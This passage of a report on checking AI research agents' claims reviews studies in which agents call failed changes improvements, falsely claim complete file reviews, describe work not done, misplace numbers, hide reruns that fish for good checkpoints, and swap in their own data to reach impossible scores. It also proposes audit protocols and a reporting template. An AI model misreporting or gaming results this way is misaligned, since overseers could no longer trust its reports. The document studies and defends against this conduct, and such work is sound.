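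The researchers compared three ways of deciding whether to keep a change: the agent's own judgment, the judgment of a stronger language model that had read the files and the edits, and the simulator's count. They tested each method in three runs of six changes, for 54 changes in all. The agent claimed that every change was an improvement, but the simulator showed no improvement for 56% of them.

| Who decided | Real improvements kept | Other changes kept | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
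|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 8 of 8 | 10 of 10 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model | 5 of 8 | 4 of 10 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The simulator | 8 of 8 | 0 of 10 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The simulator's record is perfect by definition. It kept a change only if its own count rose, so by that count it could not keep a bad change or get worse. Only the other two rows are informative. In one run where the agent decided which changes to keep, sign-ups rose from 33 to 47, 95 and 104, then fell to 98, 97 and 91, while the agent's log showed six improvements in a row.

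The stronger model was more critical, but it wrongly approved some changes and wrongly rejected others. It rejected changes that would have added 7, 15 and 16 sign-ups, for reasons that sounded like ordinary good advice about web pages. When Park and Choi switched to a task where success was visible in the files, such as a form with exactly three steps, the same model made no mistakes, though the agent's own verdicts were still useless. A better judge helps when it can see the evidence, but nobody can tell from a cell-counting program's code alone how many cells it will miss.

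One of the rejected changes removed the step that verified a user's email address. The simulator counted seven more sign-ups, but the judge objected that these would be unverified accounts. Many companies would agree with the judge, so the simulator's count, though an outside measure, was itself only a proxy for what a company wants.

This was a small pilot with one agent model, and the simulated users followed a formula, so the percentages won't carry over to other tasks. The runs started at an average of 33 sign-ups and still ended far higher under every arrangement, because the large improvements came first. But the agent's claims were wrong about individual changes, especially the later ones, and people use those claims to decide whether to let a run continue.

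### Reports of work that did not happen

An agent can also misreport what it did, regardless of its scores. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files, such as a billing program or a collection of mathematical proofs. Each set was short enough for the model to take in at once. They checked the logs of 1,140 runs and counted a file as opened if at least one line unique to it had reached the agent.

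By this lenient rule, agents skipped at least one file in 67.9% of runs. Of the reports from those incomplete runs, 80.4% were misleading, with 52.8% claiming a complete review and 27.5% not mentioning the gap. Claude Opus 5's reports always mentioned coverage, but in 36 of its 61 incomplete reviews they falsely claimed that it had read everything. Grok-4.6's reports made that claim in only 8 of its 82 incomplete reviews, but did not mention the gap in 54.

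Agents that made these false claims missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. These were not scientific tasks either, but "I checked all 44 videos" is the same kind of claim. A laboratory can test it in the same way, by comparing it with the log of files the agent opened.

Scientific papers written by agents have similar problems. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) collected 15 unanswered research questions, nearly all from scientists with ties to US national laboratories. The scientists also set the conditions a good follow-up paper would have to meet, and the agents received these in advance. Nine agents wrote 135 papers. None met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. The researchers name lenient self-checking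 as one cause. Their software restarted each agent until the agent judged its own submission complete, up to a limit of five restarts.

A paper passed only if it met every integrity criterion, and there were about 18 criteria per paper on average. If a paper has an independent 98% chance of meeting each of 18 criteria, it passes 70% of the time. At 90%, it passes only 15% of the time. GPT-6 Astra met 97.8% of the criteria and passed on 11 of 15 papers, while Claude Opus 5.5 met 90.4% and passed on 4. A report should give both the share of criteria met and the number of papers passed, because the number of passes alone makes Claude Opus 5.5 look much less careful than it was.

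### Real numbers in the wrong place

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) examined the same papers and found that a failed integrity check usually did not mean the agent had invented its results. They checked 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. Of these, 158 came from the result that the paper described, 45 were settings or extraction errors, and 53 had no proper support. The agent's files contained 47 of those 53 numbers (89%), but attached to something else. That share was 81% after they corrected for how they chose the sample.

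Typical errors were a standard deviation reported as an average, a single run reported as the mean of three, and the comparison method's score credited to the new method. The last error alone can make a failed run look like a success. The agent did not necessarily invent the other six numbers, because it may have calculated them without saving them.

The obvious automatic check, searching the agent's files for each number in the paper, accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around it in the files. The checker then repeats the comparison with up to ten slightly different values, such as 0.4573 and 0.4593 if the paper gives 0.4583. It certifies the original number only if that number matches better than all of the alternatives.

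The checker certified 85 numbers, of which 78 were correctly sourced. It certified only about a third of all the correctly sourced numbers. Most of the numbers it could not certify were also correctly sourced, so a missing certificate is a reason for a person to look, not evidence of misconduct. A language model given the same excerpts accepted nearly all the correctly sourced numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with 7 for the checker. In a test on claims not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 numbers that both accepted were correctly sourced.

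The choice of check also changed how the agents compared. The benchmark's official judge, a language model, gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol similar integrity scores, but the checker certified 14% of Opus 5.5's numbers and 63% of Sol's. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that the judge checked mainly headline figures. Of 30 papers, the official judge passed 6 and a second judge passed 12, so a pass rate means little unless the report names the judge.

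### Epoch AI's test of invention

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, describes a test in which agents exaggerated small gains. Two models each tried to invent a method for training language models, and the test compared their work with a recent human method that neither had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours on graphics processors, the chips used for such training.

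GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. But its method made training much slower, and its score included gains that the task did not allow. After the researchers corrected for both, the figure was 15%. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, according to the full report (Owen, 2026), while Owen and Bye simply say its method failed to improve performance.

Both write-ups implied success. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results, which makes a useless method look good. Fable 5's notes described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. The write-ups also described the new mechanisms at length without making it clear that they did little or came from earlier work.

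A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored higher, but it had probably seen the human method in training and based its own on part of it. The result would be a fair success for a laboratory that just wants better training, but it is weak evidence that the model can invent a method.

### A controlled study of AI scientist systems

These cases don't show whether agents choose measures because they flatter the results or just choose carelessly. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) designed experiments to tell the difference. They tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out a whole research project and write the paper. The systems had to build programs that sort rows of coloured shapes by a hidden rule. The researchers made up the task, so the systems could not have seen it in training.

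To test for metric misuse, the researchers defined two equally reasonable measures of accuracy. One gave more weight to rows with many different shapes, and the other to rows with many colours. They then mislabelled some test examples so that one measure would come out lower. A system could make its results look better by reporting only the higher one.

Agent Laboratory's choice of metric mostly followed the order in its instructions. When the instructions listed the shape measure first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, whether or not it was the flattering one. When they listed the colour measure first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. In the other three it reported only the flattering measure, but three runs are too few to mean much. The AI Scientist v2 often reported both measures and often replaced them with others. Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse.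 But an arbitrary choice of metric can produce a wrong verdict, and naming the metric in advance makes a substitution easy to spot.

The researchers found a more serious problem when they tested whether the systems made selections after seeing results. For each of 20 projects, they ranked five candidates by training and validation scores. In one version, the test scores followed the same order; in the other, they were reversed, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation scores had the best test score. Each system then made 200 choices per version about which candidate to develop or report.

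| System | Chose the worst-trained candidate, normal scores | Chose it, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 1% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 0% | 49% |

Both systems were clearly using the test scores to choose programs. This is a reasonable way to find a good one, and the earlier experiments with contest agents showed that it works. The mistake is reporting the same score afterwards as if it came from an independent test.

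Another experiment used a safeguard that other laboratories could copy. The researchers gave 20% or 30% of the test examples the wrong label, so no legitimate method could score much above 80% or 70%, respectively. With 10,000 examples, chance shifts the score by only about half a percentage point. The AI Scientist v2 nevertheless reported 100% in three of 20 runs and 97% in another. It had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data of its own, rather than training on the test data, and the papers did not always mention the substitution.

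Luo and colleagues then measured how well an auditor could find such faults. For each of four types of fault, a language model judged 200 projects, half of them faulty. It saw either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code:

| Type of fault | Accuracy with the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Leaked test data | 45.5% | 80.0% |
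| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection after seeing results | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

With the paper alone, the auditor did about as well as chance. Giving it the logs and code as well helped a great deal, although the researchers had planted some of the faults, and these may be easier to find than accidental ones. The auditor also flagged 30% of the sound projects. If only one project in ten were faulty, fewer than a quarter of its warnings would be right. That is good enough for deciding which projects a person should read first. The auditor was a model from 2025, and current models may well do better, but no model can find a discarded result from a paper that omits it.

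A newer protocol, from *Automating ML for Science* (2026), audits every run. One agent improves the analysis, and a second agent scores it only after the first has finished. Only the scoring agent sees the held-out test data. A third agent reads both agents' logs, checks anything suspicious against the actual files, and marks the run as clean or compromised.

### The A-Lab's new materials

A physical experiment can go wrong in the same way if software judges the samples. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California. Software proposed recipes for compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable, and robots mixed and heated the powders. Every crystal scatters X-rays in a characteristic pattern, so software compared each product's pattern with the one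 expected for the target. According to this automated analysis, the A-Lab made 41 of its 58 targets in 17 days.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues examined the X-ray data themselves and concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) that the A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. About two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds with the same elements as the target. Different metals share positions at random in these compounds, whereas each metal has its own positions in the predicted crystals. The two structures can produce very similar X-ray patterns, so a good match with the predicted crystal does not show that the atoms are ordered.

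The A-Lab team replied that the project was meant to demonstrate what an autonomous laboratory can do, and accepted that a human expert could analyse the patterns better. This is a reasonable defence of the robots, which did carry out the syntheses without constant help, but it doesn't support the claim of new materials, which depended on the part of the analysis that the experts disputed.

As a control, the software could also have fitted the known, disordered version of each compound to the same pattern. An equally good match would have shown that the data were not enough to distinguish the new compound from the known one. It would also have helped to report how many samples matched the target's pattern and how many of those an expert had confirmed as new.

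### A reporting template

A useful report shows what the agent achieved, what it could have achieved by choosing better among its candidates, and how far to trust the agent's own account. The example below uses invented numbers for two agents on the cell-counting task. Agent 1 produced the five candidates A to E. Agent 2 started from the same program but had three checks against hand counts during its run. After the runs, the biologist scored every candidate on 100 other hand-counted images. She had decided beforehand that a program needed an accuracy of at least 0.92.

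| Entry | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates tried | 5 | 12 |
| Gold-standard checks during the run | 0 | 3, on 20 images each |
| First candidate: smoothness, accuracy | 0.60, 0.80 | 0.60, 0.80 |
| Best candidate by accuracy: smoothness, accuracy | 0.70, 0.96 | 0.74, 0.95 |
| Submitted candidate: smoothness, accuracy | 0.90, 0.62 | 0.72, 0.94 |
| Regret | Yes | Yes, but within the noise |
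| Selection gap | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| Claimed gains confirmed by the hand counts | 1 of 4 (25%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| Verdict | Fail | Pass |

If the report gave only smoothness, both agents would seem to have succeeded. Agent 1 would look much better, with a gain of 0.30 compared with Agent 2's 0.12 and four improvements in four attempts. The biologist would probably choose Agent 1 for her next experiment, where its program would miss 38 of every 100 cells. She might also conclude that checking against hand counts had made Agent 2 perform worse.

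Whether the agent succeeded depends on the accuracy of the program it submitted, but the best accuracy among all its candidates helps explain the result. Agent 1 wrote a program that was good enough, then moved on to worse ones. It needs a better way to choose which program to submit, and a more capable model might not help. If its best candidate had scored only 0.70, no selection method could have made the run succeed.

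The report should give the selection gap alongside regret. Both agents submitted a candidate worse than an earlier one, but Agent 2's was only 0.01 worse. That is less than the standard error of 0.014 calculated earlier for 100 images, so the difference may be due to chance. If the biologist scores only some of the candidates, she may miss the best one, so the report should include the number she scored.

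The row on claimed gains gives the share of steps recorded by the agent as improvements in which the gold-standard score also rose. For Park and Choi's agent, it would be 44%. A low share shows that the agent's progress messages are a poor reason to extend a run. The final program may still be good, since one large gain can outweigh several small losses.

The number of candidates should include failed attempts, reruns and candidates the agent deleted, so it has to come from the log, not the agent's summary. Each score also needs the names of the file and run that produced it. With the code and logs attached, another person can then check the table without repeating the work.

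Each table describes one run, and agents vary a good deal between runs. Two of the fly study's eight body-tracking trials had no regret, and a laboratory that ran only one trial could have happened to get one of those two. Before preferring one agent to another, a laboratory should fill in the table for several runs of each and report how many passed, along with the typical and worst selection gaps.
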